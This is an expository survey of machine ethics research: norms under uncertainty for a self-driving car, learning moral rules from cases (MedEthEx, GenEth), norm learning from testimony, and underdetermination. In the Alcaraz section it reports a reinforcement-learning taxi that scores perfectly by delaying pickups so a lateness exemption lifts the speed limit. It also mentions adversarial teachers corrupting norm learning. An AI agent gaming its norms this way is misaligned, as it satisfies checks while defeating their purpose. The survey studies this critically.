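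In this version, the rescuers have a duty to block the shaft the miners are in, even though they don't know which one it is. The verdict that they should block neither shaft comes from the optimisation and isn't a duty in the logic. The framework avoids the contradiction by keeping the objective and subjective questions separate, the approach that Kolodny and MacFarlane rejected as an account of English.

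### "If a cyclist cannot be ruled out"

The car may be unable to tell whether the norm about cyclists applies, because that depends on whether there really is a cyclist. Engesser and Ciabattoni therefore consider norms whose conditions refer to the car's own beliefs. B*c* means that the car believes there is a cyclist, and B̂*c* means that it considers a cyclist possible, that is, it doesn't believe there is no cyclist.

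| Prohibition on moving right | Car believes there is a cyclist | Car has no belief either way | Car believes there is no cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(*r* \| B*c*) | applies | doesn't apply | doesn't apply |
| F(*r* \| B̂*c*) | applies | applies | doesn't apply |

Only the second wording means "if a cyclist cannot be ruled out, don't move right". With this wording, as with the care robot's revised rule about missed doses, missing information leads to the safer mistake.

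They also reword the other norm so that the car should move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and doesn't consider a cyclist possible. Both norms now have weight 1. Suppose again that there is no cyclist but the car can't rule one out. Moving right has a penalty of 1 and not moving right has a penalty of 0, both objectively and subjectively. The norms can never apply at the same time, so the designer doesn't have to decide which one matters more.

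Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two kinds of optimum always coincide when a problem is local and truthful, assuming that every available decision is consistent with the facts, norms and beliefs in the problem. A problem is local if the condition of every norm refers only to the agent's own beliefs, and the agent either controls or has a definite belief about whether the norm exists and whether what it requires or forbids is the case. A problem is truthful if the agent has no false beliefs about the fixed facts, although it may lack beliefs about some of them.

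In a local problem, the agent's beliefs determine which norms a decision violates. The decision therefore has the same cost in every situation that fits those beliefs, so the agent doesn't need to consider a worse case. If the beliefs are true, this is its actual cost.

The rewording is useful because a car can check its own beliefs but not every fact about the road, and an inspector with access to the car's records could establish whether it complied. But the rewording makes the optima agree partly by changing what counts as a violation, so the car now gets a perfect score even though the emergency vehicle is just as late as before.

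A car with no sensor on its right side could never rule out a cyclist there, so it could block every ambulance without violating a norm. A designer could add a norm requiring the car to look again whenever it is unsure.

False beliefs cause a worse problem. Suppose a dirty camera makes the car believe there is no cyclist when there is one. The car moves right and hits the cyclist, yet even its objective cost is zero, because the reworded norms depend only on what the car believed. The truthfulness condition excludes this case by assumption. A designer who wants the score to reflect the collision should use the reworded norm to guide the car on the road and the original norm, about actual cyclists, to evaluate it afterwards.

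Local problems are also easier to solve. Engesser and Ciabattoni show how to translate them efficiently into weighted partial MaxSAT, an optimisation problem in which a solver must satisfy some constraints and minimise the total penalty for violating optional ones. Each norm becomes an optional constraint with its weight as the penalty. Good solvers exist, though the problem can still be hard in the worst case. Engesser and Ciabattoni plan to implement the translation and test how well it scales.

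### Average or worst case?

In the miners' case, averaging and worst-case choice both recommend blocking neither shaft. They would disagree if blocking neither saved only one miner. Averaging would then favour blocking a shaft, which would save five miners on average. Worst-case choice would still favour blocking neither, even if the rescuers were 99% sure that the miners were in A, because blocking the wrong shaft would save no one.

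With the original norms, the expected-cost test implies that the car should move right if the probability of a cyclist is below 50%, since the expected cost of moving right is then less than 1. At exactly 50%, the two decisions tie. Under worst-case choice, the car should stay where it is even if the chance of a cyclist is one in a million, unless it believes that there is none.

Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging because the situations that fit an agent's beliefs may not be equally likely. This is a good objection to Cignarale's equal weights, but not to averages weighted by probabilities based on evidence. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that agents can always assign probabilities, partly because he thinks every rule for deciding without them is terrible.

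That may ask too much of a machine, since its probabilities may be little better than guesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses using a range of probabilities instead. If the chance of a cyclist is between 20% and 60%, moving right has an expected loss of 0.4 to 1.2, compared with 1 for not moving. Some theories then imply that it is indeterminate what the car ought to do, or that either decision is permissible. A cautious car could go by the worst figure in the range and stay where it is. If better sensors narrowed the range to 0% to 5%, it would move right. This seems better than ignoring probabilities altogether.

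Averaging also needs more precise weights. If the norm about cyclists had a weight of 200 instead of 2, the car should move right only if the chance of a cyclist was below 0.5%, but its worst-case choice would be the same. Kolodny and MacFarlane make a similar point about a driver at a blind intersection. Speeding through would be wrong even if there is very probably no car coming, but it might be fine if the only danger were a mud puddle. The options rank in the same order in both cases, and only the size of the possible loss differs.

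### Where the weights come from

Cignarale gives every agent the same values, which are the number of miners saved and the success rates of the drugs. Engesser and Ciabattoni leave the weights to the designer, but suggest that a more specific norm can have a higher weight than a general one, so that it takes priority when both apply. Contrary-to-duty obligations need no special treatment, because violating two norms is always worse than violating only one of them. For example, if Jones stays at home, announcing a visit as well is worse than keeping quiet.

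Expected utility theory offers another answer. If someone's verdicts about risky choices satisfy certain consistency conditions, there are provably utilities for which those verdicts always maximise expected utility. On this view, the utilities summarise moral judgments that someone has already made. The theory could help a hospital make its judgments consistent, but it doesn't determine what the hospital should do in a case it hasn't yet judged.

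Wherever the numbers come from, they place every violation on one scale. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, object that if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which doesn't match most people's intuitions. A larger penalty for a death only raises the number of injuries that would outweigh it.

A designer could avoid such trade-offs by making some norms absolute. If the list of norms is fixed, the designer can do this by giving one norm more weight than all the others combined. But an agent that chooses by the worst case then can't do anything that might violate that norm, however unlikely a violation is. A car with an absolute norm against hitting pedestrians might never drive. Averaging gives a similar result if avoiding violations has strict priority over everything else, because the car would have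 to minimise the risk of a collision whatever else it had to give up.

A less extreme way to fit absolute norms on a single scale is to cap the value of saving lives. Suppose that saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 in total, and that killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No number of lives saved could then justify a certain killing. But a 5% risk of killing someone lowers the expected value by only 50, so an agent could accept that risk to save enough people. The limit of 100 is also a moral choice, and a strange one, because once the total is close to the limit, saving another thousand people adds almost nothing.

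Another option is to ignore small risks. Engesser and Ciabattoni's car needs something like this in practice, since someone has to decide how sure its sensors must be before it "believes" that there is no cyclist. Any such threshold looks arbitrary, and small risks add up. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the car passes a hundred spots, each with an independent 0.9% chance of hiding a cyclist. The threshold lets it ignore every one of those risks, although the chance that at least one spot hides a cyclist is about 60%.

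Kolker and colleagues avoid a single scale by using hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson. The agent imagines looking back on its decision from each possible outcome. It has reason for regret if it did something wrong that another act could have avoided and was less likely to lead to. It then chooses the act with the lowest probability of regret. For example, a company that researches a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives has nothing to regret if the research fails, because it took a reasonable risk. If it had made a beauty product instead, it would regret missing the chance to save lives.

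This method requires probabilities, but it doesn't require a judgment about how many injuries are as bad as one death. It still requires the norms to be ranked. If the car applied the method to its two original norms without ranking them, not moving right would certainly cause regret about the emergency vehicle, while moving right would cause regret only if a cyclist was there. The car would therefore move right even if a cyclist was probably there, unless its designer had ranked the norm about cyclists first.

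## Learning moral rules from cases and correcting them

People often find it easier to judge a particular case than to state a general rule. A nurse may be sure that a robot should have asked one patient again and left another alone, but struggle to say why. Several researchers have therefore tried to get programs to infer rules and priorities from people's judgments, so that designers don't have to write them all in advance.

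### Four cases about refusing treatment

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, an advisory program for a dilemma much like the care robot's. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

Anderson and colleagues started from the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that people have several duties, any of which can give way to a stronger one. Ross relied on intuition to settle conflicts between duties, but the researchers wanted a rule, which they hoped to extract from cases where ethicists agree on the answer.

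An ethicist scores each act on three duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The program then subtracts the worse act's scores from the better act's:

| Case | Better act | Preventing harm | Benefiting the patient | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
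| 2. A patient refuses a drug that would only relieve some symptoms, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 4. A depressed patient refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

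In case 1, accepting the refusal scores −2 for preventing harm and trying again scores +2, so the difference is −4.

MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules. The learner receives positive examples, which the rule must cover, and negative examples, which it must not. Here the negative examples are the same four cases with the two acts swapped. From these, MedEthEx learned that one act is better than another if the differences meet any of these conditions:

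- autonomy is at least 3
- harm is at least −1, benefit at least −3 and autonomy at least −1
- harm is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2
- benefit is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2

Under this rule, the health worker should try again if the patient's refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Otherwise, the worker should accept the refusal. The scoring allows only 18 cases, so four examples were enough to determine the answers for the other 14.

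Anderson and colleagues point out that giving each duty a weight wouldn't work, and two of the cases prove it. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be the weights of harm, benefit and autonomy. Case 3 requires 2*h* + 2*b* > 2*a*, so *h* + *b* must be greater than *a*. Case 1 requires 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*b*, so *h* + *b* must be less than three quarters of *a*. These can't both be true if *a* is positive. Weights fail because a fully autonomous refusal must be accepted however much harm it does, while a slightly less autonomous one can be overridden by a fairly small harm.

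The rule can only be as good as the four verdicts. The verdict in case 2 is debatable, since the doctor could take a minute to tell the patient that the rumours are false. If the ethicist had decided that the doctor should try again, MedEthEx would have learned a different rule just as easily.

### Inducing a rule by hand

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a more general program that starts without any duties and builds up a list of them as an ethicist enters cases. One of their examples is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first two cases, only two duties make a difference:

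| Case | Better act | Staying in lane | Respecting the driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 2 |
| 2. The driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | 2 | −2 |

Swapping the acts gives two negative examples, (0, −2) and (−2, 2). The program begins with a condition that every pair of acts meets and tightens it:

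1. It starts with "lane at least −2 and autonomy at least −2", which covers all four examples.
2. It raises the bound for autonomy to −1. This excludes the negative example (0, −2), but also excludes case 2.
3. It raises the bound for lane to −1, which excludes the other negative example. The condition now covers case 1 and nothing else.
4. To cover case 2, it adds an alternative condition and raises the bound for lane until no negative example meets it. The result is "lane at least 1".

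Under the learned rule, an act is better if lane and autonomy are both at least −1, or if lane is at least 1.

Sometimes an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with the same scores. GenEth treats this as a sign that the description is too coarse, so the ethicist has to add a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale. This is sensible if both verdicts are right, but the ethicist may have made a mistake.

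After six cases, the rule for the car had five alternative conditions. One is still that lane is at least 1, and another is that preventing imminent harm is at least 1. Suppose the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the automatic control would hold the car in its lane. The first condition favors holding the lane and the second favors swerving, so the rule ranks each act above the other. The rule fits all six cases, but none of them involved a choice between staying in the lane and saving a life. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the rule, and this one would force the program to tighten the lane condition.

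They also compared GenEth's verdicts with those of five ethicists on 28 questions from four areas, including medication reminders and search and rescue. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, one of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, so the comparison tested whether ethicists share the verdicts that went into the program more than whether its rules work in new cases. Disagreement was most common on refusals of treatment, the area MedEthEx dealt with.

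### Learning from a stated reason

GenEth has to infer which features of a case mattered, but a teacher could give the reason along with the verdict. *Acting for the Right Reasons* describes an agent that learns this way, using Horty's theory of reasons as defaults.

The agent learns by trial and reward to deliver packages quickly across a narrow bridge. People wander about, and sometimes one blocks the bridge or falls into the water. By default the agent has no moral rules, so it would push someone off the bridge to save time. A "moral judge", either a person or a program, watches it. When the agent does something wrong, the judge reports what the agent should have done and why.

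The agent turns the report into a default rule. It also ranks that rule above every default it was acting on at the time. Here is how its store could develop:

| Situation | What the agent does | The judge's report | Change to the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is on the bridge | Pushes them off | Wait, because someone is on the bridge | New default: bridge → wait |
| Someone is drowning | Carries on | Rescue them, because they are drowning | New default: drowning → rescue |
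| Both, and the agent can't do both | Picks at random and waits | Rescue them, because they are drowning | Rescuing now outranks waiting |
| Both again | Rescues | None | None |

Before each move, the agent works out its duties from the store and removes any action that doesn't fit them. It then chooses among the rest by expected reward. So the moral rules limit which actions the agent can choose, and they aren't weighed against expected reward.

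A single report is enough to create a rule, whereas GenEth needs contrasting cases to identify what matters. But the agent never deletes anything, which causes trouble when judges disagree. Suppose a second judge sees the rescue in the last row and reports that the agent should have waited. The agent now ranks waiting above rescuing and rescuing above waiting. If we apply Horty's definitions to this circular ranking, each default defeats the other and neither is binding. So the agent has no moral duty in that situation and does whatever gets the package delivered fastest.

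Horty's theory excludes circular rankings, so the agent would need some way to resolve them. The paper leaves inconsistent feedback to future work. For a first version, it proposes an automatic judge that uses a consistent set of handwritten rules. That would show whether the learning works, but the agent would only recover rules that somebody had already written.

### A taxi that learns to comply

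The moral judge either flags an act as a violation or outputs nothing. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) trains an agent with a similar signal, but the signal comes from a stakeholder debate similar to the Jiminy advisor's.

The agent is a simulated taxi. Models of the taxi company and the police supply arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. For example, the company's model supports an exception for taxis to the norm against stopping on the road, but the police's model cancels the exception if there is a parking space nearby. If the norm applies and the taxi has broken it, the taxi receives a violation signal.

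The agent learns to predict both the future reward and the number of future violations for each action. Alcaraz gives these figures for a taxi that is about to pick up a customer near a parking space, where the speed limit is 50 km/h:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

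The agent keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest reward, so it drives at 50. Alcaraz doesn't subtract violations from the reward because a large enough reward could then outweigh them.

After two million training steps on a small grid, the agent earned 77 of a possible 79 points without violating a norm. In a version where waiting for a passenger carried no penalty, it earned the maximum of 140.5, again without violations. However, it did this by waiting to collect its passenger until evening, when a taxi with a passenger counted as late and was therefore exempt from the speed limit.

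Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and proposes ways to limit it. Norm avoidance is a serious problem for learning by correction. The taxi followed every norm, so a judge who reports only violations would have nothing to report. Somebody would have to notice that the exception for lateness shouldn't cover taxis that arrange to be late.

The taxi learns how to comply with its norms, but people supply the norms and the arguments about them. Alcaraz also presents an algorithm that extracts exceptions to a norm from data about behaviour, though someone has to specify the norm first.

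### Evidence from what people say and do

Most people who deal with a robot will tell it what to do, but they won't score duties or write arguments. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a system that learns from sentences such as "You should not eat on the bus". It records how people evaluate a behaviour separately from how common the behaviour is. Cheating, for instance, can be both common and forbidden.

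Some definitions of a norm combine what people do with what they demand of others. Olson and Forbus attribute one such definition to Vasanth Sarathy, in which an instruction is a norm only if enough people follow it and demand that others do too. Under this definition, a rule against cheating would stop being a norm if too many people cheated.

To handle uncertain evidence, Olson and Forbus use Dempster–Shafer theory, which Sarathy, Matthias Scheutz and Bertram Malle had also used for learning norms. It lets a learner leave part of its belief uncommitted. Suppose one teacher says that eating on the bus is forbidden, and the learner gives this a weight of 0.6 and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. Another teacher says that it is permitted, and the learner gives this 0.5. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The learner multiplies the weights:

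| | Second teacher: permitted (0.5) | Second teacher: uncommitted (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First teacher: forbidden (0.6) | Contradiction: 0.3 | Forbidden: 0.3 |
| First teacher: uncommitted (0.4) | Permitted: 0.2 | Uncommitted: 0.2 |

It discards the contradiction and divides the other results by the remaining 0.7. The belief that eating is forbidden is then 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Adding the uncommitted part gives an upper limit of about 0.71. A learner with no evidence would have a range from 0 to 1, so the theory distinguishes ignorance from conflicting evidence, whereas a single probability of 50% could represent either.

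The weights can also be assigned to a set of possibilities. Olson and Forbus imagine a child in a restaurant who sees someone throw peanut shells on the floor while nobody objects. This suggests that throwing shells is allowed, but the child can't tell whether it is optional or obligatory.

Behaviour is weaker evidence of norms than this example suggests. Alcaraz criticises a method by Scheutz and a colleague that infers obligations from recorded behaviour, because it assumes that nobody in the recordings is misbehaving. The method can also treat a convenient choice as a norm. If everyone takes the lift to the tenth floor, it may infer that using the stairs is forbidden.

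False teaching is a problem for learning from testimony too. Dempster's rule treats its sources as independent. If ten people each say that insulting nurses is fine, and each statement has a weight of 0.6, the rule produces a belief of more than 0.999 in that claim, even if they all got the idea from the same joke. A learner can give unreliable teachers less weight only if it can identify them.

Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, propose a different defence. They give the learner a few moral prohibitions that no teacher can change, along with rules for deriving other judgments from them. They tested the system with a questionnaire from research on moral development, used to test whether someone can reach moral conclusions despite being told the opposite. The system still evaluated the moral situations correctly, and it could learn conventions.

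This makes sense for rules that designers are very sure about, but protecting a rule from malicious teachers also prevents other teachers from correcting it. For example, if a fixed prohibition on causing pain had no exception for injections, a nurse couldn't teach the robot to make one.

### When the same person says different things

People also change their instructions. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, describe a program called SocialBot that decides what it may tell others about a user. Unless the user has permitted it to share something, it assumes that it may not. Here are three pairs of statements by a user called Karli:

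| Earlier statement | Later statement | What the program may do |
|---|---|---|
| Don't share my medical records | You must share my health conditions with my children | Tell her children about her health conditions |
| You must share my health conditions with my children | Don't share my medical records | Tell nobody |
| Don't tell my husband about my prescriptions | You may share my medical records | Share her records, but not tell her husband about her prescriptions |

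A permission can make an exception to an earlier, broader prohibition, but a broad prohibition that comes after the permission cancels it. A narrow prohibition stays in force despite a broader permission, whichever comes first.

The program may still misinterpret Karli. In the second row she may have forgotten to mention her children, and in the third she may have changed her mind about her husband. Olson and colleagues accept that what someone says gives only an estimate of what they believe. In both cases the program stays silent, which is usually safer because nobody can take back a secret once it is out. Silence would be a bad choice, though, if the children needed to know about an inherited disease.

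SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues. Olson and colleagues constructed the dialogues to cover every type of conflict and wrote the correct answers themselves. The program only had to decide whether to share a preference, such as a liking for juice. The test therefore confirms that the program follows their rules for resolving conflicts, but not that people mean what those rules assume.

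### What to give up

With Karli, the program can often let the latest statement win, because she is the authority on her own wishes. A moral judgment that contradicts stored rules is harder to deal with, because there may be several ways to restore consistency. Suppose the care robot has three rules:

```
competent      :- oriented.
accept_refusal :- refuses, competent.
allow_walk     :- asks_to_walk, competent.
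```

A patient who is oriented, meaning she knows the date and where she is, refuses her heart medicine because she wrongly believes it is poison. The robot accepts her refusal, and a nurse says it should have asked again.

The robot derived its verdict from the first two rules and its beliefs about the patient. If the nurse is right and the beliefs are true, at least one of those two rules has to change. Deleting the third would achieve nothing. One repair changes what counts as competence, and the other adds an exception to the rule about refusals:

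```
Repair A:  competent      :- oriented, not false_belief.
Repair B:  accept_refusal :- refuses, competent, not false_belief.
```

Both stop the robot from accepting the refusal. But they have different effects on a question that the nurse didn't consider:

| | Original rules | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept her refusal? | yes | no | no |
| Let her go for a walk? | yes | no | yes |

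Repair B seems better, because a mistake about a pill is no reason to keep someone indoors. It also changes fewer verdicts, which is a reasonable aim when there is no evidence against the others. But changing fewer verdicts can't be the only test. If the patient believed that the whole hospital was trying to poison her, it might be right to reconsider whether she was competent to go out alone.

Both repairs conflict with MedEthEx's case 2, in which the ethicist wanted the doctor to accept a refusal, even though it was based on false rumours, because the drug would do little good. Someone who trusts that verdict would have to limit the exception to refusals that could do serious harm. A system can check for such conflicts only if it keeps its old cases. GenEth keeps its cases and can trace each part of a rule back to the ones behind it. The agent on the bridge keeps only its rules and their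 ranking, so it can't check whether a new correction reverses a verdict that an earlier judge approved.

The remaining option is to reject the nurse's judgment. She may have been tired, or may not have known that the patient had already discussed the medicine with her doctor.

### Reflective equilibrium with data

Anderson and colleagues present MedEthEx as a version of Rawls's reflective equilibrium because it derives a principle from cases and revises the principle when new cases require it. But Rawls allowed revising either the principle or the judgment about a case, while MedEthEx always revises the principle and keeps the ethicist's verdict.

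In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) propose a version that works in both directions. Researchers would write moral principles as logic or code, collect judgments about cases from representative samples of experts and the public, and compare the principles with the judgments on a growing set of test cases.

One of their examples is an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys that gives priority to patients in better general health. Tests could show that this seemingly reasonable principle disadvantages poorer patients, who are more likely to have other illnesses. The designers could then revise the principle and test it again.

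Awad and colleagues don't provide a rule for deciding whether to revise a principle or a judgment when the two conflict, and leave this to collective reflection. The choice can be difficult even with plenty of data. For example, a German commission ruled that self-driving cars must not use people's ages to decide whom to save, while surveys found that the public was typically willing to spare the young over the old, and more surveys wouldn't show whether the commission or the public was right.

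Awad and colleagues discuss several responses. Researchers could give the public more information, such as what life on dialysis is like, or use public opinion only to break ties between ethical theories. They could also try to estimate what people would think without ignorance, confusion or bias. This last idea is attractive, but someone has to decide what counts as a bias. The commission might say that a preference for saving the young is one, and many people would disagree.

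### What the teachers' judgments are evidence of

A nurse's statement that the robot should have asked again is good evidence that she thinks so, but it is evidence that she is right only if she judges such cases reliably. If experienced nurses know the facts, judge independently and agree, a moral realist can treat their agreement much as a doctor treats several matching test results. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they all learned the same hospital policy, and the same could be true of ethicists who have read the same books.

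Anderson and Anderson respond by restricting machines to decisions on which ethicists agree. This is a good precaution, but ethicists have agreed on things that later generations rejected. Someone who thinks morality depends on what people accept will find that history less worrying, but must still say whose acceptance counts.

*Acting for the Right Reasons* distinguishes internal justification, where the reasons the agent has support an act, from external justification, where the reasons that really exist support it. If a bad moral judge trained the agent on the bridge to ignore drowning people, ignoring them would be justified internally but not externally. The agent couldn't discover this from the reasons it has stored.

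A more cautious design stores only what people think. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) include in each norm the person who holds it, as in "Leo believes cooking in the morning is impermissible". Like Robin Hood's belief about Little John's rule, this statement only reports somebody's norm, so the robot can record what Leo and his neighbours think without deciding who is right.

But to act on such a record, the robot also needs a moral rule about when to defer to Leo. For Karli's medical records, "follow the patient's wishes" is easy to defend, because her wishes are a large part of what makes sharing the records right or wrong. A rule that the robot should defer to Leo about whether to rescue his neighbour would be much harder to defend. Leo's testimony alone can't establish either rule, since the robot would already need a reason to trust him on the question.

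## What observation leaves open

Even if the nurse who teaches the care robot never gives a wrong verdict, the robot could still learn the wrong rule, because she judges only the cases that come up and the robot registers only a small part of each one.

### Levels of abstraction

A driver only needs to know whether a traffic light is red, amber or green, while the people who build the light need to know the wavelengths. Floridi's *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test* uses examples like this to explain what a description leaves out. An observable is a variable with a set of possible values and a statement of what feature it represents. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) presents the use of levels of abstraction as a general method for philosophy.

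Stating what a variable represents is essential. If one ward records a "dose" of 5 in milligrams and another in millilitres, they have the same variable but different observables, and a robot that moves between the wards could poison somebody.

Floridi also describes "files-chess", in which a spectator sees which column each piece is in but not which row. A rook that moves up its column seems to stand still, a bishop's move looks like a rook's, and captures seem to happen at random. The rules of chess haven't changed, but the spectator can't work them out.

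A second spectator, who sees only the rows, would not supply quite everything the first one misses unless the spectators could tell identical pieces apart, though Floridi thinks otherwise. For example, neither spectator could distinguish two white rooks in one pair of opposite corners of the board from two white rooks in the other pair.

Every level of abstraction leaves something out, often harmlessly, as when a care robot ignores the colour of the curtains. But a moral model can judge only what its observables let it describe, and even when it can describe a new case, past verdicts may not settle it.

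### Five verdicts, eight rules

Suppose the robot has three yes-or-no observables, which give 2³ = 8 possible situations. The nurse has judged five of them:

| Case | Is the pill important? | Did the patient refuse it yesterday? | Does she refuse it today? | Should the robot tell the nurse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | no | no | no |
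| 5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | ? |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | ? |
| 8 | no | yes | no | ? |

If a rule is any way of assigning yes or no to all eight cases, there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The nurse's verdicts leave the last three answers open, so 2³ = 8 rules fit everything she has said. In each of those three cases, four of the eight rules give yes and four give no. Vidal points out in *Unbiased Learner* that this even split always occurs when a learner allows every possible rule. Such a learner can't generalise, so somebody would have to show it every case.

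That is feasible with eight cases. Ten observables give 1,024 situations, and if the nurse judged 1,000 of them, more than 16 million rules would still fit those judgments. MedEthEx could settle the 14 unjudged cases only because it was restricted to rules of a particular form. Without that restriction, 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways of judging them would have fitted equally well.

*Limitations on Inductive Learning* tested three learning algorithms on concepts defined by just three yes-or-no features, the same number as in the nurse's problem. All three performed very poorly. The paper also proves, by a counting argument, an upper limit on how many concepts an algorithm can reliably learn.

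So a learner needs some further assumption, which computer scientists call a bias. The most common one is that the simplest rule that fits is the right one. But as *7.6 Limitations*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, explains, which rule is simplest depends on the language used to describe the cases. Here are two rules that fit the nurse's verdicts:

- **Refusal rule:** tell the nurse if the pill is important and the patient refuses it today.
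- **Change rule:** tell the nurse if the pill is important and the patient has changed her mind since yesterday.

The refusal rule is simpler in the table's vocabulary, where the change rule has to be written as "the pill is important, and she refused it on exactly one of the two days". If the designer had replaced "refuses it today" with "has changed her mind since yesterday", the change rule would be the simpler one. The robot would still have exactly the same information, because it can work out either feature from the other and yesterday's answer. The two rules disagree about case 6, in which the patient misses an important pill for the second day running, and a robot with the change rule would keep quiet.

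Moral assumptions can also narrow the options. Suppose that a refusal today never counts against telling the nurse. Then the answer in case 5 determines the answer in case 8, because if the robot needn't report a second refusal of an unimportant pill, it needn't report that the patient took it. The assumption also excludes any rule that has the robot tell the nurse in case 7 but not in case 6. Three rules are left. If a refusal yesterday never counts against telling the nurse either, the answer in case 1 determines the answer in case 6, and two rules are left. They differ only over whether to tell the nurse that the patient has taken an important pill after refusing it the day before.

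These assumptions are plausible but not certain. Yesterday's refusal might count against a report if the nurse already knew about it and had decided to wait. The five verdicts can't support the assumptions, since all eight rules fit those verdicts perfectly.

Even if simple rules have predicted later verdicts well, that record is evidence about case 6 only if unjudged cases resemble judged ones, which is another assumption of the same kind. This problem of induction doesn't make science hopeless, so it shouldn't make moral learning hopeless either. But it does mean that the robot's rule rests on a bias as well as the nurse's verdicts, and that someone can reject the bias without ignoring any of the evidence.

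Even a full set of verdicts wouldn't determine the reasons behind them. In *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*, Baumann develops the idea that considered judgments about cases can fit several moral theories, just as data can fit several scientific theories. A consequentialist and a Kantian might both accept the refusal rule, one because missed doses do harm and the other because the robot has a duty of care. In a separate paper, Baumann uses this idea to challenge moral realism. Even if the main moral traditions can agree on every correct verdict, as some philosophers hold, they would still disagree about why those verdicts are correct. The choice of theory would affect the explanations a robot gives. It could also affect the robot's verdicts if the theories agree only on these eight cases and the designers later add a fourth observable.

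### Matching records, different situations

Suppose two patients refuse the same pill in the same words, and a robot can observe no difference between them. The first has thought it over and dislikes the side effects. The second is refusing because her son has threatened to stop visiting if she takes it. The robot should accept the first refusal and tell the nurse about the second.

No rule over the robot's observables can get both right. Let *o*(*s*) be the values of the observables in situation *s*. A rule *J* takes those values and returns a verdict, so if *o*(*s*) = *o*(*t*), then *J*(*o*(*s*)) = *J*(*o*(*t*)). If the correct verdicts for *s* and *t* differ, the robot gets at least one wrong. More training can't help, unlike in the counting argument, where a verdict on case 6 would settle that case. Suppose one in ten patients with this record is under pressure. A robot that must either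 accept or report, and that always does the same thing for the same record, will be wrong at least one time in ten.

The robot may have a better option, such as asking each patient in private whether anyone has told her to refuse. Asking would be reasonable in both cases, and the answer would give the robot something new to observe, though a frightened patient may not answer honestly.

An agent judging someone else faces the same difficulty with intentions. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) call this the intention inference problem in *Presumed Innocent?* and say that many theories of moral judgment either ignore it or assume a solution without evidence.

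People do seem to infer intentions before they judge. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) reports a study that asked 100 people about a man called Hank who diverts a runaway trolley. The study varied how many people stood on each track and whether one of them was Hank's brother. If Hank diverts the trolley from one stranger towards two strangers, people mostly think he acted impermissibly. If he does the same to save his brother, they are more lenient, because his loyalty explains an act that would otherwise suggest he wanted to kill.

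Their model of these judgments treats an outcome as intended if removing that outcome from Hank's decision would have changed his choice. If nobody were on the side track, he would still divert the trolley away from five people, so the death there is a side effect. The model starts with assumptions about what people generally want, including a low probability that they want to kill anyone, and updates them by Bayes' rule when Hank acts. It then combines the inferred intention with the numbers of people saved and killed.

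The model's predictions correlated with participants' answers at 0.97. That is an impressive fit, but the model has several adjustable numbers that could help produce it, such as one that makes a brother worth 30 strangers to somebody who puts loved ones first. A good fit also shows only how people judge, not whether they judge well. They may be too quick to assume good or bad intentions, and a machine that copied them would then make the same mistake.

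### A jury that didn't see the shove

Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira's *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty* presents a program that judges an act nobody saw. In the example, a man has died on a trolley track below a footbridge, and witnesses saw Ian on the bridge. The jury must decide whether Ian shoved him onto the track intentionally, which would violate the doctrine of double effect, or bumped into him by accident.

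Two facts would make an accident more likely: that Ian was running, and that the bridge was slippery. Before hearing any evidence, the program gives each a probability of 40%. It also contains the probability of an intentional shove for each combination:

| | Slippery bridge | Dry bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Ian was running | 5% | 55% |
| Ian wasn't running | 45% | 97% |

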